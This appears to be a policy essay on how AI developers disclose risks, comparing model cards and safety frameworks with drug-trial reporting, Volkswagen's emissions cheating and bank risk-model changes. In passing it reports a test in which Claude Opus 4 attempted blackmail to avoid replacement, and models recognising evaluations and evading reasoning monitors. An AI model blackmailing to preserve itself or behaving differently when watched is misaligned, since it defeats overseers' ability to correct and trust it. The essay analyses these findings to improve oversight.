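Anthropic's model cards are more concrete than its S-1. In the S-1, Mills reports, the company acknowledges that AI models in general, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. In its May 2025 model card for Claude Opus 4, it described an experiment in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that another model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails indicated that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic also explained in the card that the test deliberately left the model few other options. Readers need both the rate and the caveat to judge the finding, and the general statement in the S-1 includes neither. Similarly, Anthropic rates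 the likelihood of sabotage in its first Risk Report, while the passages on sabotage quoted from the S-1 give only the consequences.

A company's liability for a misleading S-1 can far exceed SB 53's fines, so the law penalises the S-1 more heavily even though it is the vaguer document. Facebook could try to invoke a statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements accompanied by "meaningful" cautions, but the Ninth Circuit held that its broad warning that it could not provide "absolute security" was not meaningful enough. That safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings.

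### Warnings as evidence

Among the risk factors in its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The fear is realistic because someone suing a developer for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a published warning of that harm is good evidence that the developer foresaw it.

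The same sentence can thus protect a company against its shareholders, who can't complain of a risk they were told about, and expose it to claims from the victims. A lawyer trying to limit both dangers would want boilerplate that is broad enough to cover any disaster but too vague to prove that the company knew of a particular one. Legislators could weaken this incentive by barring plaintiffs from using a developer's safety disclosures to prove negligence, much as American courts already exclude evidence that a defendant made repairs after an accident. But that would take away some victims' best evidence, and a developer that had foreseen a disaster and done nothing would benefit most. Protecting only disclosures that the developer followed with the safeguards it promised would be fairer but harder to administer.

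Chakravorti mainly objects that the prospectus covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how the company's products could harm everyone else. It describes catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to the company. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and argues that its status as a public benefit corporation supports this. Delaware law requires such companies to balance shareholders' interests with those of the public, and to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. His register of AI harms, compiled with Oxfam, ranks 103 entries by severity and records who bore the harm.

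Some of his examples, including a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for another developer, are weak criticisms of Anthropic. Anthropic already publishes model cards and Risk Reports for the public, but they lack his column for who bears the harm. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Neither would meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the documents the law requires would not have to cover them.

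### A test for model cards

The Facebook ruling suggests that developers should check every sentence in a model card that contains "may", "might", "can" or "could" to see whether what it describes has already happened.

1. Separate the event from the harm. In "models may bypass security controls, which could lead to data loss", the event is the bypass. If a model has bypassed a control and no data was lost, the first "may" is wrong and the "could" is fine.
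2. Search for the event in testing, in internal use and in customers' use, for this model and for the earlier models from which the developer carried the sentence over.
3. If it has occurred, write that it has, where, how often and in how many attempts. An event in an artificial test counts, but the card should describe it as a test result and explain how artificial the test was.
4. If it has not occurred, state how hard the developer looked. When 300 independent runs produce no instance, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 instances in a million uses.
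5. If nobody looked, write that instead of "may".

The SEC alleged, among other things, that nobody at Facebook had the job of passing the investigators' findings to the people writing the filing. An AI developer has incident logs, red-team reports (the findings of people it asks to attack its own model) and staff who monitor internal use, and someone has to check all of these sources before the developer publishes a model card. This would also help the developer legally. SB 53's defence requires a misleading statement to have been reasonable, which would be hard to show if the author never asked the monitoring team.

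Facebook's objection about stale events applies here too. Readers may learn little about the current model from one that misbehaved two years ago and has since been retrained and withdrawn, and a card that listed every such episode would be unreadable. The developer can leave out an old event when it can explain why the cause no longer exists. A claim that the problem was fixed needs a test result to support it, because the next model often comes from the same training methods.

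If the test is used alone, a developer can pass it by deleting every sentence that contains "may". The test works only if every card must address a fixed list of dangerous events and mark each one as observed, not observed after a stated number of attempts, or not tested.

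## Selective reporting of test results

A developer required to mark every dangerous event as observed, not observed or not tested could still mislead readers by choosing which attempts to count. A student who sits five practice exams and shows her parents only the best mark gives them a true result that tells them little about how she will do in the final. Companies do something similar when they choose which tests to run, which results to publish or which outcome to call the main one in order to get a favourable answer. The best evidence comes from drug trials, because American regulators hold the results of trials that never reached a journal, and researchers have compared them with the published results.

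### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on 275 depressed adolescents. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took an older antidepressant and 87 took a placebo. Before the trial, the company wrote a protocol that named two main outcomes: the fall in a patient's score on a standard depression scale, and the share of patients whose scores improved by a set amount. The protocol treated 4 points on the scale as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

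*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the company's data according to that protocol. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a gap of 1.6 points that could easily be due to chance. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome named in the protocol.

Yet a 2001 journal article on the trial presented paroxetine as safe and effective for adolescents. It reported statistically significant results for only four outcomes, none of which were in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan that staff wrote about two months before learning which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and received none.

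The internal report compared the drugs with placebo on 28 outcomes. If a drug does nothing, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of looking significant, so 28 independent comparisons have a 76 percent chance of producing at least one false success. The real chance was lower, because measures of depression overlap. But a company that picks its main outcome after seeing the results still has a good chance of being able to report a success for a drug that doesn't work.

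The article also understated the harm. It reported five patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, whereas the reanalysis found 11, against two on placebo. Part of the gap arises because the reanalysis included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. The company had also obscured the problem by recording most of these events as "emotional lability". Classifying some cases requires judgment, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect them of bias because doubts about the article had brought some of them together. They made their data available for others to check.

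In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to settle charges and claims over several drugs. The US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* says the Paxil plea was for misbranding, because the drug's labelling was misleading about patients under 18. The government also alleged that GSK had helped prepare a misleading article and had not made available data from two other trials in which Paxil failed in young patients. The settlement left those allegations unproven, and GSK later denied that the article was false or misleading.

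The journal attached its first formal warning to the Study 329 article in September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge has since dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

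### Vioxx

A company can also choose when to stop counting adverse events. Merck compared its painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, mainly to see whether Vioxx caused less damage to the stomach and gut. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. The true number was 20. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, a Merck memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two of the article's authors had known this four and a half months before publication. Including the three missing cases raises the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx from 4.25 to 5 times the risk on naproxen.

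Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date it had set in advance. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in *Expression of Concern* in December 2005 that the omission raised doubts about some of the article's conclusions. They later pointed out that the trial had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Setting a cut-off in advance normally prevents selective reporting, but this one left a month more for the drug's expected benefit to show up than for its main danger.

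Merck gave the missing cases to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 2000, and the FDA posted a review with all 20 heart attacks the following February, according to CMAJ's timeline. But the journal did not warn its readers until nearly five years later, after Merck had withdrawn the drug because it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. The case suggests that SB 53's confidential summaries to state officials won't by themselves correct a misleading model card.

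### What the journals left out

Drug companies must report all mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA to get a drug approved, so the FDA's files show what is missing from the journals. Erick Turner and colleagues used these files in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) to trace 74 studies of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's judgment | Studies | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
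|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published studies, 48 (94 percent) looked positive, but the FDA judged only 51 percent of all the registered studies positive. The drugs worked better than placebo on average, but the benefit looked 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished studies or journals had rejected them.

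*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, a later study of 105 depression trials, explains how failed trials were published as successes. In ten cases the published article omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped a main outcome with a secondary one, which nobody could have detected from the article alone.

Outsiders have no equivalent file for AI tests. If a frontier developer ran 74 tests of dangerous capabilities and described 51 in its model card, only people inside the company would know about the other 23.

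### Registries and how well companies complied

The remedy in medicine was to make companies register trials before they knew the results. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials unless they had been registered before enrolling patients. In 2007, Congress required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government database, within a year of completion. Each entry lists the trial's main outcome and expected completion date, so anyone can see when a company hasn't published results and check whether a published article changed the main outcome.

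Many sponsors have not complied. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 41 percent on time and 64 percent at all. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and much higher for sponsors that ran many trials than for those that ran few. DeVito and colleagues attributed the low reporting rates to a lack of enforcement.

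Six years later, FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that the duty to report results very probably covers, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, but its website shows no fines in the past five years, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results. Two lawyers who advise companies told Al-Faruque that some don't know about the duty or forget the deadline.

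Reporting has still improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison on 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from about a tenth to 47 percent, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved. Thirty trials are too few to show that registration caused the improvement, but the trials of one drug, vilazodone, suggest a connection. Its two positive trials had registry numbers and were published in journals, while its five negative trials had no registry numbers and were not published, though the negative trials may simply have been older.

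DeVito and colleagues could calculate a rate of non-compliance because the registry showed which results to expect. Without a registry, an unreported result looks the same as a test that nobody ran, as in Dye's model.

### Gaps in model cards

Developers can avoid disclosing bad test results in several ways, including by publishing a model card late or not at all. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 has since made it unlawful to report late on a new frontier model.

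The second gap concerns elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for instance by improving the instructions, giving it tools, training it further or allowing more attempts. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the model has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker would keep trying. Either result would be accurate, but of little use to readers who don't know how many attempts the model had.

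A developer can also test a version of the model that customers never get. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where users vote on which of two models answers better. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version ranked far lower. Researchers who studied the site also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. If 27 equally good variants differed only through random noise in the voting, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. A developer worried about crossing a capability threshold could use the same method to get a low score instead.

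A model can also diverge from its documentation after release. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an analysis of seven models from around 2024 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this "documentation drift". Developers released substantial updates with few technical details, and one update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its performance so much that programmers began calling it Claude 3.6. The analysis also found that developers often dropped tests once their models had mastered them. This can be harmless for tests of general knowledge, but a perfect score on a test of dangerous knowledge is the result that readers most need to see.

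*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, from developers and outside testers, for how much context they provide. Each report received 0 for no information, 1 for a little or 2 for full detail on each of nine elements, and the average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what the testers examined (1.25), and lowest on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15) and what access and resources they had (0.35). Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on selection and payment, and 13 gave none on access.

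Practice varied even within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication, so the company could write fuller reports but did not always do so. The scores measure how much the reports disclose, not how good the tests were. A report that said it had no review process, and explained why, would earn full marks for that element. The newest report dates from February 2025, so the study can't show whether SB 53 has changed anything.

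Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety tests, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some questions between editions, so part of the fall may reflect harder questions. But IBM's score suggests that a company can answer most of them if it wants to.

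STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, addresses many of these gaps for tests of chemical and biological risk. Developers who follow it explain what danger each test represents, which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to elicit the ability, how the scores compare with those of human experts and what result would have changed their conclusion. The last item matters most for selective reporting, because a developer that doesn't say what result would worry it can interpret any score as reassuring. But STREAM covers only the tests a developer chooses to report, so it can't reveal any that were left out.

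### Volkswagen and tests that do not describe use

Reporting every test result is not enough if the product behaves differently during the test. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained what regulators call a defeat device, software that monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the laboratory test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at 10 to 40 times the permitted level, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015.

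The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud while trying to show Europe how clean American diesels were. In 2013 it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in normal driving with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and the roads did not explain the Volkswagens' results.

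Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. More frequent laboratory tests would not have caught the cheating, because the cars passed every time.

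AI models can also distinguish tests from real use. Tests often contain artificial details, such as an implausible company name or a password left in plain view, and a model may remark in its written reasoning that the situation looks like an evaluation. In its November 2026 model card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated and said that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But if a model recognises more tests than its predecessor did, the same score is weaker evidence that it behaves well.

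Suppose a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises and misbehaves at its normal rate in the rest. If it recognises 80 percent of tests and misbehaves in 0.5 percent of all tests, its rate in the unrecognised tests, and probably in real use, is 2.5 percent. A card that gives only the 0.5 percent figure understates the model's normal rate fivefold. Testers usually estimate the share of recognised tests from the model's written reasoning, so the estimate will be too low if the model recognises some tests without writing this down.

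The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its engineers wrote the software in order to cheat, whereas a model can learn to spot tests without anyone intending it. Recognising a test also may not change how a model behaves, so developers need to measure whether it does. Anthropic reported in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests after the company suppressed the internal patterns it associated with recognising a test. The closest equivalent to on-road measurement is to monitor how often a model misbehaves in real use and publish that rate beside the test result. Before release, testers can use realistic material, such as past customer requests with the personal details removed.

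### Registering AI evaluations in advance

A registry for AI evaluations could work much like the one for clinical trials. Before testing a model, the developer would file its planned tests for each dangerous capability. Each entry would give the model version, the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, the main measure and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer would then have to account for every registered test in the model card, including any it abandoned.

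A registry can accommodate the pace of AI development. Clinical trials last for years, while developers revise their models weekly and often invent a test after noticing something odd. But a registry need not forbid unplanned tests, which find some of the most important problems, as long as the card distinguishes them from planned ones. Developers can also change their plans if they record the date and reason for each change. SmithKline Beecham amended the protocol for Study 329 in 1994 and 1996, for instance when it recruited fewer patients than planned, but the problem lay in outcomes that did not appear in any version of the protocol.

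A better objection to publishing test plans is that some details should stay secret. A public list of tests for biological weapons could guide an attacker, and test questions that reach the internet may end up in the training data of later models. The developer could instead file the full plan confidentially with a state office and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Auditors could later use the fingerprint to confirm that they were reading the original plan.

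The most serious difficulty is that a developer can secretly run a test before registering it. A drug company can't easily hide a trial that needs 275 patients and 12 medical centres, but an engineer can run an AI test in an afternoon, see a worrying score, and then register a weaker version that the model will pass. A registry would stop this only if developers also kept automatic logs of every test run and an outside auditor could inspect them.

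Registration also protects less against weak tests when the company hopes for a null result. A careless trial usually hurts a drug company, which has to show that its product works, but a careless test helps an AI developer that hopes to show its model can't do something. The registered plan should therefore include evidence that the test can detect the ability. For example, a developer could train a copy of the model to hide an ability it has and see whether the testers recover it.

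Even so, registration looks worthwhile for the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. There are few of these, and developers already have to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess thresholds. Requiring registration for everyday research would be a mistake, because the paperwork would discourage people from investigating. Enforcement should also be easier than for clinical trials, because there are perhaps a dozen large frontier developers, compared with thousands of trial sponsors. An official could check each model card against the developer's list of registered tests by hand. The record of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that someone has to make these checks and fine developers that leave entries blank.

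## Unannounced changes to methods and commitments

Filing a test plan in advance fixes the method for one model. Readers also want to know whether a developer's newest model is more dangerous than its last one, and if the developer changed its method between the two without saying so, they can't tell. The change could make the newer model look safer than it is. If the developer discloses the change and how it affects the results, readers can adjust for it.

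### The accounting rule on consistency

US accounting rules let a company change an accounting method only if a new standard requires it or the company can justify the new method as preferable. The company must explain the change in the notes to its accounts and state its effect on profit. It must also recast the earlier years it presents as if it had always used the new method, unless that is impracticable. If the change was voluntary, the company must file with the SEC a letter from its auditor on whether the new method is preferable.

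Suppose a company's profit under its old method was $100 million last year and would be $105 million this year, but this year it adopts a method that adds $20 million to any year's profit. If it doesn't recast last year's figure, profit appears to rise 25 percent, from $100 million to $125 million. If it does, the reported rise is about 4 percent, from $120 million to $125 million.

The rules are looser for estimates, such as how long a machine will last. A company that revises an estimate doesn't recast earlier years, but it must disclose the effect if it is material. In 2023 Alphabet raised the estimated life of its servers from four years to six, and reported that this and a similar change for network equipment had added $3.0 billion to the year's profit. Anyone who thought the new estimates too generous could subtract the $3.0 billion.

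The SEC has a similar rule for market-risk figures, which companies publish outside the audited accounts. A company that materially changes the model behind such a figure must explain why in its annual report and give comparable figures for the two years.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By early 2012, the office's London traders had built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank measured the risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. JPMorgan used a 95 percent confidence level, so a VaR of $67 million meant it expected to lose less than $67 million on 19 trading days out of 20. VaR does not estimate how large the loss could be on the remaining day.

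In January 2012 the value-at-risk (VaR) of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new model, and its VaR halved overnight, from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The traders had not reduced their position, and by the end of March they had tripled it.

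Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet mistake, which the bank's task force described in January 2013. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. A rise from 100 to 110 should be measured as 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet would calculate 4.8 percent. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

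On 13 April JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, almost the same as the previous quarter's $69 million. It did not mention the new model. On 10 May it announced $2 billion of trading losses, which eventually reached $6.2 billion. It also abandoned the model and restated the first-quarter figure as $129 million. Investors learned of the model change on the same day as the losses, more than three months after the bank made it.

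Even the old model did not indicate a loss that large, though VaR covers a single day and the losses built up over months. But under the old model, the office's risk had risen 87 percent in one quarter, which would have prompted questions in April.

Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in its model of interest-rate risk. The bank had put much of its deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time, into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its internal measure showed more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's supervision, it began to assume that deposits would stay longer. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank had not removed any risk from its balance sheet. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

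Both banks changed the measure after it went over a limit. That looks bad, but people tend to examine a measure closely only when it starts to constrain them, and sometimes the measure is wrong. JPMorgan's staff thought the old model overstated the risk. The accounting rule handles this uncertainty sensibly by permitting the change and requiring the company to show its effect.

### How often safety frameworks change silently

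Safety frameworks have no equivalent rule. SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change, but not to list what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers would miss if they relied on the developer's own account of a revision.

Zhu collected 43 framework versions from all twelve developers that have published a framework, along with the changelog, announcement or redline (a copy of the new text with every edit marked) for each revision. Seven developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the developer is bound ("will" or "may"), what the developer discloses, or what happens after a given result.

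For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. The answer could be yes (announced), no (silent), or in between (partly announced), when the company named the topic but not the direction or substance. The silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
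- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The companies had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64 percent, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent. These examples come from the study:

| Change | What the company wrote about it | Category |
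|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with permission to deploy them with mitigations | The old and new rules, side by side | Announced |
| Microsoft cut its discussions of how to improve the framework from every six months to every twelve | That it was "adjusting" the schedule to match regulation | Partly announced |
| Google DeepMind removed the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research | That it had "sharpened" its definitions | Partly announced |
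| OpenAI turned a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access into an option to use outside evaluators | Nothing, in a list of twelve changes | Silent |

The rate measures candour, not safety. Meta, for example, openly announced what may be the largest loosening in the table. The rate also leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71 percent and the lenient rate 43 percent.

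Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) loosened them by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and when those are included, loosening accounts for slightly under half of all material changes. These counts don't measure whether the new commitments are as valuable as the old ones.

On the strict measure, companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies mentioned the topic of the change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make its direction clear when they weakened a commitment.

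The study has one human author, Zhu, who designed the categories and settled the disputed cases. Versions of Claude did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the sample. When two of these models re-coded a sample of fifty commitments, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and their strict rates were three and six points lower. The lenient rate was less stable and fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The results also depend on how finely the text is divided. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the rates are 49 and 20 percent. Under all these variations, readers still can't identify a large share of changes, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

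Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Staff who write a changelog may describe the new measures because they are proud of them. They may also group changes by theme, such as "more flexible testing", and not notice how many separate promises each theme alters. No comparable figures exist for other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

### Anthropic's framework

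Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often than any other developer has revised its own framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that goes back to the first version.

| Version | Some of the main changes | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Original policy, with a promise to pause scaling or delay release if safeguards fell behind | – |
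| 2.0, October 2024 | Routine interval between full assessments doubled to six months | Itemised changelog |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds added; promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance dropped | Itemised changelog |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the threats that the stricter security standard must stop | Changelog and redline |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Announcement, no redline |
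| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Thresholds redefined; changes to the review and circulation of Risk Reports | Changelog and redline for each |

Some of these accounts are frank. With version 2.0, Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late under the old interval. With version 2.1, it said it was dropping a commitment and explained why. The exclusion of insiders came in the same month that Anthropic first applied the stricter security standard. The timing was awkward, but critics could point to it because the company had published the change and its reasons.

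Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two scenarios, both of which depend on what competitors are doing.

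The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is that a careful developer that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had also acted slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have made the future safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

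In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund at first disliked the update but later viewed it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a commitment it won't honour. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But many people had read the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

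Anthropic published its reasoning at length, and it is fairly persuasive, but the company's account of what changed is much thinner. Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which 58 were unannounced on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 loosened, removed or relocated them. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Williams and Freund add that radiological and nuclear risks disappeared from the policy without explanation. Zhu counts the end of the unilateral pause as announced, which is generous, because the announcement never uses the word "pause". In the policy, Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in the changelog, but the entry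 for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement.

One of the changes closely resembles JPMorgan's. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to make a written case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which Williams and Freund identify as the company's earlier definition of the next level up. The announcement did not mention this. Statements before and after the change that no Anthropic model had crossed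 the research threshold would therefore refer to two different thresholds.

The evidence of a motive is much weaker than the resemblance suggests. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before it changed the policy, and it must now publish regular Risk Reports whether or not a model crosses a threshold. Both versions of the policy are also on its website, whereas JPMorgan's investors could not see the bank's models.

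Anthropic has given fuller accounts since then. The entry for version 3.4 lists and explains five changes, including an unflattering decision to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The company's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, so readers can compare versions.

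On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause, which supports those who thought the promise mattered less than the company's judgment. But a published rule lets outsiders check whether a company should have paused and when it may resume. Two days after the pause, version 3.4 was still the current policy (Anthropic, 2026), and it leaves both decisions to the company outside the two competitor scenarios.

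### Whether publishing both versions is enough

Evidence from securities filings suggests that a duty to list changes is useful even when anyone can compare the old and new documents. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier. Most companies reuse last year's text, so a large change in wording is unusual. An investor who bought shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and bet against those whose reports had changed most would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month, or over 22 percent a year, after adjusting for known sources of risk. Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as the news foreshadowed in the new wording became public.

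Investors could read both texts for free and had a strong financial incentive to compare them, but most missed the changes. Few readers of safety frameworks have a comparable incentive, though The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

AI has made comparing versions much easier, as Zhu's method shows, and a journalist could now do it in an afternoon. That weakens the case for a duty to list changes but does not remove it, because outsiders can compare only the versions that remain available. Anthropic meets its legal duties under SB 53 mainly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the list of changes but can't check it. A company is also legally responsible for its own list. Dropping a commitment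 without mentioning it is a pure omission, but a list that claims to cover all material changes and leaves one out is a half-truth, which SB 53's ban on misleading statements should cover.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The existing duties are weaker. California requires developers to explain only why a framework changed, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog on how and why it changed. A company can satisfy both with a few sentences about themes. The study's five revisions after SB 53 took effect had a strict rate of 67 percent, compared with 60 percent for the three before it, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

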